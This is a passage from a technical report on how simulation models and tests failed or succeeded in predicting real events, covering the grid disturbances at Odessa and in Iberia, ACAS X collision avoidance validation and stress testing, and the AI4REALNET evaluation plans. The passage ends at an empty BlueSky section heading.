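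P = 1,000 (aV² + bV + c), with a + b + c = 1.

The three terms describe equipment that behaves like a fixed resistance, equipment that draws constant current and equipment that draws constant power. In Model A, the whole load draws constant current (b = 1). In Model B, half of it behaves like a fixed resistance and half draws constant power (a = c = 0.5).

| Voltage | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
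| 98% | 980 MW | 980.2 MW |
| 90% | 900 MW | 905 MW |
| 60% | 600 MW | 680 MW |

Engineers can't use a recording of a mild voltage dip to tell the two models apart, because both have the same slope near nominal voltage (2a + b = 1). Better tuning to that recording would not help. In a deep dip, the models differ by 80 MW, enough to affect whether the voltage recovers.

The usual safeguard is to tune the model on some events and test it on others. Hauer asked whether the corrected model also reproduced earlier disturbances in which generators tripped at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. He listed two, from 1992 and 1993, in which the swings had died out. These would have been a good test because a model tuned to reproduce instability might have too little damping under ordinary conditions. The BPA team's reply reports no results from such a test.

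Load models have improved since then, but the problem remains. In slides published by NASPI (2013), a North American group that promotes synchronised grid measurements, Kosterev wrote that engineers can tune load models to reproduce past events accurately, but that the models predict future load response "only in principle, and not in detail".

The outage led to more testing of power plants. CIGRE US National Committee's *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) describes how the western grid's coordinating council required performance tests at power plants, with updates every five years, and used the results to validate models.

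### Odessa in 2021 and 2022

The inverters at solar and wind plants run software that determines within milliseconds how they respond to a fault. Between 2016 and 2020, several faults in California caused solar plants to cut their output unexpectedly. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory reliability standards for the US and much of Canada, investigated them. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) covers the first widespread event of this kind in Texas.

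On 9 May 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power plant near Odessa and caused a short circuit on one phase. Protection equipment cleared the fault within three cycles, or 0.05 seconds, and the voltage recovered almost at once. The gas plant lost 192 MW, solar plants as far as 200 miles away lost 1,112 MW, and wind plants lost 36 MW, a total of 1,340 MW. The solar and wind plants' own protection and control systems had reduced their output, although the fault had not cut any of them off from the grid.

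A larger event followed at Odessa on 4 June 2022. NERC's *Quick Reference Guide* gives a total loss of 2,555 MW, including output from several conventional generators. Slides by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, put the solar loss at 1,709 MW across 14 sites (NASPI, 2022). Nine of those sites had also lost generation in May 2021. ERCOT traced the solar loss to eight causes, the largest of which accounted for only 445 MW, so fixing one fault in the software would not have prevented most of it.

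In 2021, NERC's investigators found that some inverters had tripped because they lost track of the grid's voltage angle, which they follow with a control called a phase-locked loop. Others had tripped because the voltage was too high for a fraction of a cycle. Many plants had also set their protection exactly at the limits in a NERC standard, although their equipment could have withstood more.

### Why the plant models did not show the trips

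Planners mostly use positive-sequence models, which combine the three phases of the grid into one balanced voltage and typically advance in steps of a quarter of a cycle. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) models calculate the voltage wave in each phase separately and in much smaller steps, which takes far more computing time.

A positive-sequence model can miss the effect of a fault on one phase. Suppose the voltage on one phase briefly rises to 130 per cent of nominal while the other two stay at 100 per cent and the phase angles don't change. The positive-sequence voltage is the average, (130 + 100 + 100)/3 = 110 per cent. An inverter that trips when any phase exceeds 120 per cent would disconnect, but the model would show it still connected. The model might also miss a spike that lasted only a millisecond, because the spike could fall between two time steps.

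NERC compared what each type of model can represent, using the causes of solar trips in this and earlier events.

| Cause of trip | Positive-sequence model | EMT model |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-locked loop loses the voltage angle | No | Yes |
| Overvoltage for a fraction of a cycle, at the inverter or feeder | No | Yes |
| Overcurrent on the AC side | No | Yes |
| Reverse current or low voltage on the DC side | No | Yes |
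| Inverter miscalculates the frequency | No | Yes |
| Sudden jump in phase angle | Yes | Yes |
| Feeder protection measures a low frequency | No | No |

An EMT model can show these trips only if it includes the protection that caused them. ERCOT had EMT models for 15 of the 18 affected solar facilities, but had received most of them before it introduced detailed quality requirements. When ERCOT ran its standard tests for high voltage and phase jumps, neither the positive-sequence nor the EMT models showed the trips that several solar plants had experienced. The inverters' hard-coded limits and timers appeared to be missing from the models.

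NERC distinguishes between a model's fidelity (whether it represents the plant's functions well enough) and its quality (whether its settings match those of the installed equipment). The Odessa models had problems with both. Tuning can correct a wrong setting, but it can't make a model reproduce a trip whose cause the model doesn't represent.

In 2021, NERC had not yet seen a full validation of the EMT models. The evidence from 2022 is stronger. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association of engineers who work on integrating new energy sources into the grid, reports in *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?* that none of the positive-sequence or EMT models for the roughly 1,700 MW of plants involved could recreate how their plants responded to the fault.

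At one plant, all the inverters stopped producing current, but their capacitors stayed connected and the plant's reactive power rose from 9 to 16 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). ERCOT had not known that this could happen. While the inverters were producing no current, the plant could not control its voltage, so a new voltage set point from an operator or a controller would have had no effect.

Several plants also cut their output by much more than required about six minutes later, when the frequency rose slightly above normal, to 0.011 Hz beyond the band in which plants need not respond. ERCOT's rules call for a change equal to a plant's full capacity for a deviation of 3 Hz, so the plants should have cut output by 0.011/3, or 0.37 per cent of capacity.

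### NERC's alerts and standards

NERC had tried to fix these problems with advice, issuing alerts in 2017 and 2018 and publishing two guidelines. After the first Odessa event, it found that the industry knew about the guidelines but was not following them consistently. Plant owners could also comply with the existing protection standard by documenting their settings, even if the plant then tripped at voltages it should have withstood.

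The modelling standards had similar gaps. MOD-032 governs the models that plant owners submit to planners. In 2021 it did not make clear whether owners had to supply EMT models, and it left checks of model accuracy optional. MOD-033 requires planners to compare their system models with real behaviour at least every two years, but a planner can meet that requirement using a disturbance that never triggers the protection in question.

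In its 2021 *Odessa Disturbance Follow-Up*, NERC called for standards that require plants to stay connected through ordinary faults, and for checks of each plant's real performance against its model. It planned to have its working group request these changes. In October 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards in the US, ordered NERC to write new standards on plant performance by November 2024, data and model validation by November 2025, and planning and operational studies by November 2026.

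In May 2025, NERC also issued an alert at its highest level on the performance and modelling of inverter-based plants. Two months later, FERC approved PRC-029-1, which requires these plants to stay connected through specified voltage and frequency disturbances. As of October 2026, the last of the three deadlines is a month away, and FERC's order allows until 2030 for all the standards to take effect.

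New rules may not fix older plants quickly. NERC warned in 2021 that some inverters have software limits that their owners probably can't change. For these plants, the realistic aim is a model that trips under the same conditions as the plant.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

During the blackout in Spain on 28 April 2025, voltage rose too high, unlike in 1996, when it was too low. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), this was the first blackout in the continental European grid to involve rising voltages and a cascade of generators disconnecting. The expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published this final report on 20 March 2026.

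ENTSO-E's press briefing *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the sequence of events. At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation tripped in the province of Granada. Another 727 MW tripped in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its AC connections to France and Morocco. Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, all the demand in both countries, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

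Many Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed proportional to their active power. A hypothetical plant set to absorb reactive power at a power factor of 0.98 would absorb about 102 MVAr when producing 500 MW, which helps hold the voltage down. If its output fell to 300 MW, it would absorb only 61 MVAr, and the voltage would rise even if it was already high. A plant with dynamic voltage control would absorb more as the voltage rose.

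When generators tripped because of high voltage, they stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators tripped. Operators had reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power, but they had to switch them by hand and did not have time. Automatic load shedding also failed to stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers reduces the flow on the lines, and lightly loaded lines push the voltage up.

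ENTSO-E's summary and briefing explain this sequence, but neither compares a simulation of the blackout with the recorded voltages. Readers therefore can't tell from them how closely the panel could reproduce the event, or whether the operators' own models would have predicted it. The panel's recommendations on oscillations include modelling.

The blackout would in any case be difficult to reproduce because the data are incomplete. The panel had trouble getting good data in Spain, and according to Modern Power Systems, some was still missing when the panel published its factual report in October 2025. Also, ENTSO-E could only estimate how much generation was lost from units below 1 MW, and its evidence for the trips included reports from one inverter manufacturer.

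The panel also found that many protection settings differed from requirements or did not suit the grid. If a modeller had assumed that every generator met the requirements, some would have stayed connected in the simulation after they had tripped in reality. The quality problem at Odessa was similar, as engineers there also needed to know the settings in the installed equipment.

Some of the investigators' other findings can't come from recordings alone. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) cites the panel's analysis of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, and says that a lack of it did not cause the collapse. Engineers need a model to work out what would have happened with more inertia. Physics supports the report's conclusion, since inertia does little to limit voltage, but a published comparison of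 the model's results with the recordings would make the details easier to trust.

### How these errors would affect a controller's score

If developers had tested a controller for power transfers on the standard western model in early 1996, the test would not have penalised it for choosing the flows of 10 August, because the simulated grid would have remained stable after the same trips. A reward for delivering more cheap power to California would have pushed the controller towards such flows during training. The same model error affected human planners, who used simulations to decide how much power the lines could carry. The utilities reduced an operating limit by 150 MW for the summer of 1997 because their stability software still represented the DC line inadequately.

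More test scenarios would not necessarily help, as the Odessa fault of May 2021 shows. ERCOT's studies had already included single-phase faults like this one, but not the resulting loss of solar generation. A controller that used ERCOT's models to prepare for the fault would have planned to replace little more than the gas plant's 192 MW, about a seventh of the real loss. The Texas grid survived, with frequency falling to 59.817 Hz, but it would have had much less margin if a controller had cut reserves to match the model.

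Domain randomisation, which PNNL used to prepare its load-shedding agents for different faults, would help with some of these errors. Developers could vary the share of motors in the load and the response of steam turbines to cover much of what was wrong in 1996. However, an inverter model without a phase-locked loop cannot trip on the loss of one, whatever its parameters, so an agent could train on millions of randomised faults without encountering the event that occurred at Odessa.

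The Iberian blackout would have exposed a different weakness in the load-shedding agents, which could only disconnect load and so would probably have raised the voltage further. Even a perfect simulator would have revealed this only if the tests had included an overvoltage cascade.

EMT models of whole grids would remove some of these errors, but NERC calls a system-wide EMT simulation of Texas a significant undertaking, and reinforcement learning needs a very large number of simulated events. A more practical approach is to train the controller in a fast simulator, then test its decisions in EMT models of the areas where inverters matter most. Developers could also test the controller in every model that fits the available recordings and judge it by its worst score. After the 1996 outage, they would have used both the BPA and Powertech models, because a controller that worked in only one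 might have depended on the wrong explanation of the outage.

All of this requires a real grid to compare with. The synthetic Texas grid in PNNL's largest published test has no real counterpart, so nobody can validate it against a recorded disturbance. Before a utility used an agent tested on that grid, its engineers would need to retrain or at least retest the agent on a model of their own grid, and check that model against disturbances they had not used to tune it.

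## ACAS X: collision avoidance tested on simulated encounters

ACAS X is a family of airborne systems that tell pilots how to avoid a collision, in most versions by climbing or descending. It is a last safeguard if air traffic control fails to keep aircraft apart. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on it in 2009 to replace an older, rule-based system. ACAS X has since been simulated, flight-tested, standardised and approved for commercial flights.

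A computer calculates ACAS X's policy from a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave, rather than learning it from experience. An error in that model can lead to a bad policy, and a test that contains the same error will not reveal it.

### The rule-based predecessor

The older system, TCAS II, is compulsory on large airliners worldwide. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how it works. When another aircraft may become a threat, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which warns the pilots to look out for it. If they need to manoeuvre, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". To choose one, TCAS assumes that both aircraft will continue in a straight line and that the pilot will respond after 5 seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest climb or descent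 that gives enough.

Pilots don't always respond as the designers of TCAS assumed. In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS had instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The second crew also descended, as TCAS had instructed, and TCAS did not reverse its instructions.

TCAS also issues many unnecessary alerts. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that more than 80 per cent of recorded US alerts occur during normal operations. About half come from aircraft deliberately flying 500 feet apart vertically in good visibility. The last revision of the TCAS rules, version 7.1, contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

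### How the policy is computed

The designers of ACAS X model collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (here the positions and velocities of the aircraft), a set of actions (the possible advisories, including none), the probability of each next state after each action, and a penalty for each outcome. The penalty is very large for a near mid-air collision and small for an advisory, with an additional penalty for reversing an advisory's direction or demanding a steeper climb.

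Dynamic programming then finds the policy with the lowest expected total cost. It starts at the moment when the aircraft would be closest and works backwards, one time step at a time, using

J(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)].

Here J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next.

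In an invented example, a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory a penalty of 5. Two aircraft are at the same altitude at the last moment for a decision. Without an advisory, they have a 1 per cent chance of a near collision, so the expected penalty is 10. A climb advisory reduces the chance to 0.2 per cent, which gives an expected penalty of 5 + 2 = 7, so the best action is to advise a climb. If the aircraft have drifted apart by then, no advisory is necessary and the penalty is 0.

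If, one step earlier, the aircraft have a 30 per cent chance of still being at the same altitude at the next step, waiting has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. Climbing at once has a penalty of 5, plus 1 for the remaining 0.1 per cent chance of a near collision, for a total of 6, so it is better to wait. If the chance were 90 per cent, waiting would have an expected penalty of 6.3, and the system should alert at once.

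Plots of a simplified version of the policy show a similar delay when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. The delay surprised many engineers who had worked on TCAS, which never waits like this.

The full problem can have 10 million states, yet the calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produces a lookup table of about 300 megabytes. The onboard system estimates the state of both aircraft once a second. Because its sensors are imperfect, it keeps a weighted set of possible states and consults the table for all of them.

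Engineers still have to choose the penalties, and Holland and colleagues describe how much the choice matters. Their first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS, including ten times in 21 seconds in one encounter. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. After nine versions and fifteen months, ACAS X reversed its advice about two-thirds less often than TCAS.

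### Encounters generated from radar data

Recorded flights contain too few dangerous encounters to test ACAS X. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs Europe's air traffic research programme, therefore based its assessment on encounter models, which are statistical models that generate pairs of aircraft trajectories with the same characteristics as real ones.

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes how the organisation, which supports air traffic management across Europe, built its model:

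1. Its engineers collected 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries, nearly all from 2015 and 2016. They found about 1.6 million encounters between two aircraft.
2. Where the data showed that TCAS had issued a resolution advisory, they removed the effect of the pilot's response from the trajectory.
3. For the safety tests, they selected 22,876 encounters in which the aircraft passed within half a nautical mile of each other horizontally. They counted how often each combination of features occurred, such as miss distances, speeds and changes of course.
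4. They drew random combinations from these counts to generate millions of new encounters, each about 70 seconds long.

In the safety tests, every pair of aircraft passes within 500 feet horizontally. EUROCONTROL reasons that once two aircraft come that close, it is only by chance that the distance wasn't zero. A climb or descent also hardly changes the horizontal distance. The vertical distance varies widely, so the tests include encounters that would have ended safely even without the system's intervention.

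MIT Lincoln Laboratory built the US model for the FAA using nine months of American radar data. To measure unnecessary alerts, the developers also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had alerted.

### Risk ratios and alert rates

A near mid-air collision is an encounter in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The standard measure of safety is the risk ratio:

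risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it).

A ratio of 5 per cent means that one near collision happens with the system for every twenty that would have happened without it. Some of these are unresolved, meaning the system failed to prevent them. Others are induced, meaning the aircraft would have missed each other without the system's advice.

| Evaluation | TCAS II | ACAS X | Reduction in risk | Reduction in alerts |
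|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues, US | 8.96% | 4.80% | 46% | 40% |
| Holland and colleagues, US | 3.60% | 1.48% | 59% | 59% |
| EUROCONTROL, Europe | 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% | 16–24% | About 60% |

*Pilots follow the advisories. Holland and colleagues give the reduction in alerts as 50 per cent in one passage.*

In EUROCONTROL's simulations, the generated encounters would have led to 3,835 near collisions without a collision avoidance system. TCAS reduced that to about 190, and ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, reduced it to between 140 and 160. The figure of 140 applies when the other aircraft broadcasts its satellite-derived position through the ADS-B system, which ACAS X can use more fully than TCAS can.

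The risk ratio for TCAS ranges from 3.6 to 9 per cent across the three evaluations, although its rules changed little in those years. A risk ratio therefore depends on the encounters, sensor errors and pilot responses used in the evaluation, as well as on the system itself. It makes sense to compare TCAS with ACAS X within one row of the table, but not to compare ACAS X results from different rows.

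ACAS Xa also has some weak areas that the averages don't show. It did worse than TCAS when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system and flew between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. EUROCONTROL traced this to encounters in which one aircraft climbs or descends after the other, and ACAS Xa tells a pilot to level off after crossing the other aircraft's altitude. The risk was very small with either system, as fewer than 0.2 per cent of near collisions remained when both aircraft were equipped. When one of the two pilots ignored the advice, ACAS Xa reduced the risk by 47 per cent, a gain much larger than the loss at these altitudes.

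ACAS Xa also missed a European target from 2015, which required a corrective advisory in at least 95 per cent of very close encounters. In 86 such encounters from radar data, TCAS gave no corrective advisory in 2 and ACAS Xa gave none in 13. The working groups responsible for the standard accepted this shortfall in exchange for fewer alerts and a lower overall collision risk. The criteria were meant to guide development rather than approval, and the simulations showed no harm to safety, but the groups did relax a requirement after seeing the result.

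### How many uneventful runs are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent runs. The probability of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After 1,000 runs without a failure, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

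*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate of mid-air collisions for jet airliners at about one in 100 million flight hours. To show from flight experience alone that a new system keeps the rate at or below this level, airlines would need 300 million flight hours without a collision. A thousand airliners flying ten hours a day would take 82 years to fly that many hours. If one collision occurred in that time, they would need to fly even more.

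Encounter models avoid most of the simulation work by leaving out uneventful flying. For its main safety comparison, EUROCONTROL ran 9 million encounters, which it considers equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. At 70 seconds each, the encounters amount to only 175,000 hours of simulated flight.

Importance sampling takes the same idea further. Testers deliberately generate dangerous encounters more often than they occur, then give each one a smaller weight in the result. If p(x) is the real probability of encounter x and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

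(1/n) Σ p(x)/q(x), with the sum taken over the encounters that end in failure.

In a hypothetical example, the other aircraft suddenly switches from climbing to descending in one encounter in 100,000, and the system fails in a tenth of those cases and never otherwise. The true failure rate is therefore one in a million. A tester who samples encounters at their natural frequency needs about 100 million to see 100 failures, enough for an estimate accurate to about 10 per cent. If the tester puts the sudden descent in half of all encounters, 2,000 runs produce about 100 failures. The tester weights each failure by the descent's natural frequency divided by its simulated frequency, 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimate is then 100 × 0.00002/2,000, which is again one in a million.

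EUROCONTROL similarly ran 6.6 million of its 9 million encounters in the one altitude band where ACAS Xa appeared to do worse when both aircraft were equipped, then scaled the results down to that band's share of traffic. Without the extra runs, it would have seen too few failures to confirm the difference.

The saving depends on the encounter model, because p(x) comes from it. If sudden descents occur once in 20,000 encounters, the true failure rate is five times the estimate, and further runs won't reveal the error. Encounters that the model can't generate contribute nothing to the result. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that the previous European encounter model did not adequately represent encounters like the one at Überlingen.

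### What the flight tests could add

The FAA planned a proof-of-concept flight test for August 2013. Its technical centre in New Jersey would replace one aircraft's TCAS unit with a prototype that combined the ACAS X table with existing TCAS sensors. Pilots would then fly staged encounters against aircraft with and without TCAS. Holland and colleagues list twelve scenarios, some with a real conflict and others with normal procedures in which the system should issue no alerts or cause little disruption. They also mention a second test, planned for 2015, with the new surveillance software.

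Both Lincoln Laboratory papers on ACAS X appeared before the flights, so they describe the plans but not the results. The FAA wanted to know whether the table worked in real avionics as it had in simulation, and whether pilots found the alerts acceptable. Twelve staged scenarios could not have confirmed a risk ratio. Even if they had been a random sample of real encounters and each had gone well once, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate would be about 22 per cent.

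Real flights matter more for surveillance, the part of the system that tracks other aircraft. According to EUROCONTROL, billions of simulated flight hours support the advisory logic, but the tracking software has only tens of thousands of hours of data behind it, often from flight trials. Tracking faults could therefore remain hidden until airlines use the system. Two recent faults in new TCAS equipment involved surveillance, and engineers took more than a year to find and correct them. EUROCONTROL recommends monitoring ACAS Xa throughout its operational life.

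### Searching for the most likely failures

When encounters are sampled at random, the system handles most of them well. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing to search for failures directly. In this method, a reinforcement learning agent is trained to cause a near mid-air collision in the simulator. The agent controls variables that would normally be random, such as sensor noise, aircraft manoeuvres and pilot responses.

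The ACAS X simulator is complicated, so the agent controls its random events indirectly. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the agent chooses the seeds for the random number generators. The same seed always produces the same random events, so the testers can replay any failure exactly. At each step the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability of what happened, and it receives an infinite penalty if the run ends without a near collision. The total reward is therefore highest for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a near collision.

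For example, suppose one near collision requires three independent events that each have a probability of 0.1, and another requires one event with a probability of 0.0001 and two with a probability of 0.9 each. The first sequence has a probability of 0.001 and scores ln(0.001) = −6.9. The second has a probability of 0.000081 and scores −9.4. The agent should prefer the first, which engineers should also worry about more.

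*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how a team used the method on several ACAS X prototypes while the FAA was still developing the system. The team searched for the most likely near collisions in encounters between two or three aircraft. It also ran a differential search, comparing ACAS X with TCAS to find where the new system does worse. The team analysed the near collisions and reported them to the developers, who could use them to improve the design and assess the remaining risk.

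The three-aircraft tests are particularly useful because there is little recorded data on such encounters. EUROCONTROL had too few European examples to build a reliable model of them, and did not simulate them.

A stress test can prove that a failure is possible in the simulator, but it can't prove that a system is safe. The search may miss failures, and finding none doesn't put an upper bound such as 3/n on the failure rate, because the runs are not a random sample. The agent also takes its probabilities from the simulator. If the simulator gives slow pilot responses an extremely low probability when they are common, the search will rank the resulting collisions as far less likely than they are.

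### The neural network for drones

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can advise horizontal turns. Its lookup table is very large, so researchers proposed compressing it into neural networks that approximate its values. However, a network can produce a strange output for an input that falls between the ones its developers checked.

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a method for proving that a statement about a neural network holds for every input in a given range. Their networks consisted of units that output zero or their input, whichever is larger, so each unit is in one of two linear cases. With 300 units, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Reluplex solves the linear equations first and considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to.

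The team applied this to networks for an ACAS Xu prototype. For example, they proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. For some other properties, they found counterexamples that developers can inspect.

These proofs concern single decisions, but a network could give reasonable advice in each state and still lead an aircraft into a collision through a sequence of turns. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most research on these networks had examined single-decision, or open-loop, properties rather than whether the networks avoid collisions. They analysed the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's position and so the network's next input.

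Bak and Tran's method rounds the network's inputs to a grid, so it has finitely many cases to check, and works backwards from collisions to find which earlier states could lead to them. When the method couldn't prove the system was safe, they made the grid finer. They eventually found collisions that also occurred in the original system, without any rounding. The result applies to an early prototype of the network, not to the table behind ACAS Xa.

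Even a successful closed-loop proof would depend on the assumptions in its equations about how fast a drone turns, how the intruder moves and how accurate the sensors are. If a real intruder turned more sharply than the equations allow, the proof would not apply. Formal verification can rule out unexpected behaviour between test points, which simulation can't do, but engineers still need flight data to know whether the equations are right.

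### Whether the tests share the policy's errors

The developers of ACAS X reduced the risk of shared errors in several ways, some more convincing than others.

The best evidence comes from a test that exposed an error in the model. In 2012, ACAS X issued 10,363 advisories during approaches to parallel runways, compared with 7,580 for TCAS. It issued more because the model used to compute its table did not include parallel approaches, in which aircraft fly close together on purpose. The test scenarios included them because they came from real operations and from separate models of particular procedures. The developers responded with ACAS Xo, a version with its own table for such approaches.

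The repeated tuning is a weakness, because Holland and colleagues scored all nine of their versions on the encounter models and recorded data they also used for the final comparison. The tuned costs may therefore suit those encounters better than new ones. EUROCONTROL's later test used different traffic, and the reduction in risk was only 16 to 24 per cent, compared with 59 per cent in 2013. Overfitting could explain part of the difference, but so could changes to both systems, different traffic and different assumptions about sensors. The reduction in alerts remained about 60 per cent.

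EUROCONTROL's model is not fully independent either, because its engineers started from the structure of Lincoln Laboratory's model, though they used their own data and changed which features depend on one another. If the original structure leaves out an important relationship, both models could have the same gap. Replaying real radar encounters avoids this problem, but, as expected given how rare near collisions are, EUROCONTROL could use the replays only to judge alerts, not to estimate collision risk. EUROCONTROL also left wind and future traffic out of the tests.

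The way the tests model pilots gives more reason to trust the comparison with TCAS than the absolute level of risk. The table allows for a wide range of response delays, but in the standard test every pilot responds after exactly 5 seconds, accelerating at 0.25 g to a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS assumes these same values, so the test probably favours TCAS if it favours either system. ACAS Xa still did better, and its advantage grew when one pilot didn't respond at all.

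Real pilots also respond late, too weakly or too sharply. If one of two aircraft at the same altitude receives a climb advisory 15 seconds before they meet, it gains about 210 feet with the standard response. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to respond instead of 5, it gains only about 85 feet, which counts as a near collision. EUROCONTROL's validation tested only the standard response and no response. The risk ratio of 4 per cent therefore applies to pilots who give the standard response, and the real ratio is probably higher for both systems.

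The claim that ACAS Xa is safer than TCAS for today's traffic is well supported, because separate organisations reached the same conclusion using different data, and any errors their studies share affect the results for both systems. The exact size of the benefit is much less certain.

### Approval and use in 2026

The FAA issued its technical standard for ACAS Xa and Xo in February 2020. In 2022, EUROCONTROL recommended that Europe consider ACAS Xa acceptable. The International Civil Aviation Organization has adopted it as a standard, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed the necessary rule change in *Introduction of ACAS Xa for operations in the single European sky*. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that by early 2026 regulators in both the US and Europe had acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace, but it gives no figure for how many aircraft carry the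 system.

Interest in the US has grown since January 2025, when an airliner and a military helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington. FlightGlobal reported on a bill, not yet law at the time, that would press the FAA to plan for widespread adoption of ACAS X. In 2026, a House committee approved the ALERT Act 62 to 0. According to AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act*, the act would require certain aircraft to carry collision-mitigation technology by the end of 2031, but would also accept simpler equipment, such as portable receivers that show nearby traffic.

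The FAA simulated the Potomac collision for the accident investigation. With a prototype of ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, the helicopter's crew would have received a traffic advisory 73 seconds before the crash. ACAS Xa on the airliner would have issued only a traffic advisory, as TCAS would, because both systems suppress resolution advisories below a certain height above the ground. Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS programme, told investigators that the FAA would have had to lower that limit for either system to instruct the airliner's pilots to climb.

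## AI4REALNET and BlueSky: shared tests for grid, rail and air traffic

AI4REALNET is an EU research project that tests AI decision support in open-source simulators: Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of just under €4 million, according to its coordinator, Bessa, in *AINETUS*. The partners include the grid operators RTE and TenneT, the Swiss railway company SBB and Delft University of Technology, which develops BlueSky.

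EUROCONTROL could compare ACAS X with TCAS because both systems faced the same encounters and the same measure of risk. Research on learned air traffic control mostly lacks such a common test. In *BlueSky-Gym*, Groot, Leto and colleagues (2024) note that many groups build their own simulators and scenarios and often don't publish the code, so other researchers can't easily check or compare the results.

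### How AI4REALNET plans to evaluate AI assistants

AI4REALNET's *Holistic framework for AI in critical network infrastructures* starts its evaluation with use cases that copy real operating situations involving human operators, and adds indicators for judging the AI. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a progress report in the European Commission's research database, the project has defined 62 indicators and 12 test scenarios. They cover technical qualities such as robustness, as well as trust, usability and collaboration with humans.

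To measure robustness, the project uses perturbation agents, programs that disturb the AI while it works. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) applies them to reinforcement learning agents in Grid2Op, changing what the controller observes but not the simulated grid itself. For example, a line may be at 97 per cent of its limit while the controller reads 90. If the controller waits until a line reaches 95 per cent, it will do nothing and the line may overload. Standard Grid2Op tests can't show this weakness because they give agents the exact state of the grid.

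The project measures resilience separately, by how well an agent recovers from a disturbance. Two agents might lose the same number of points because of a false reading, but one could recover within ten minutes while the other leaves the grid poorly arranged all day.

Errors can affect both the controller's readings and the traffic itself. To test a controller against a pilot who turns late, for example, developers have to change the simulator's response as well as the controller's observations.

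The tests with human operators use an interface called InteractiveAI, which shows the state of the network, warns of risks and suggests actions. The protocols measure workload, trust and user experience. Reported trust is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, of which 10 are wrong. One operator accepts them all. Another rejects eight of the wrong ones and five of the good ones. The first operator probably reports more trust but carries out five times as many wrong suggestions. In a simulator, testers can plant wrong suggestions and count how many the operators reject.

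Using many indicators also makes false findings more likely. If testers compared two equally good assistants on 62 independent indicators at the 5 per cent significance level, they would have a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶²) of finding at least one false difference. Testers therefore need to decide beforehand which indicators matter most.

### Results published so far

Most of this work is still planned. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out the method for two validation campaigns, which are to produce all the project's results. CORDIS's progress report for the year to September 2025 gives no figures from tests with operators.

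In May 2026, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* listed twelve deliverables:

- Six contain plans only: the evaluation protocol, two exploitation plans, two data management plans and a communication plan.
- Three are software: two versions of the simulation environments and a first release of the AI components.
- The other three are the framework with its use cases, a position paper and a report on communication activities.

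None of them reports validation results. A few results appear in papers by the project's researchers. Of the 20 publications on the same list, 12 have titles about power grids, and none is specifically about railways or air traffic. One grid paper evaluates the user experience of a decision-support tool for congestion and is the closest match to the planned tests with operators.

CORDIS also reports, without giving a figure, that an agent trained by imitation outperformed deep reinforcement learning baselines. This is plausible, given how well imitation did in Jiangsu, but it compares learning methods and doesn't show whether the agent helps an operator.

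The software components were still separate when Bessa presented them to LF Energy, an organisation that hosts open-source energy software. The partners planned to combine them on a computer at RTE in April 2026, with further releases in September 2026 and March 2027.

### BlueSky

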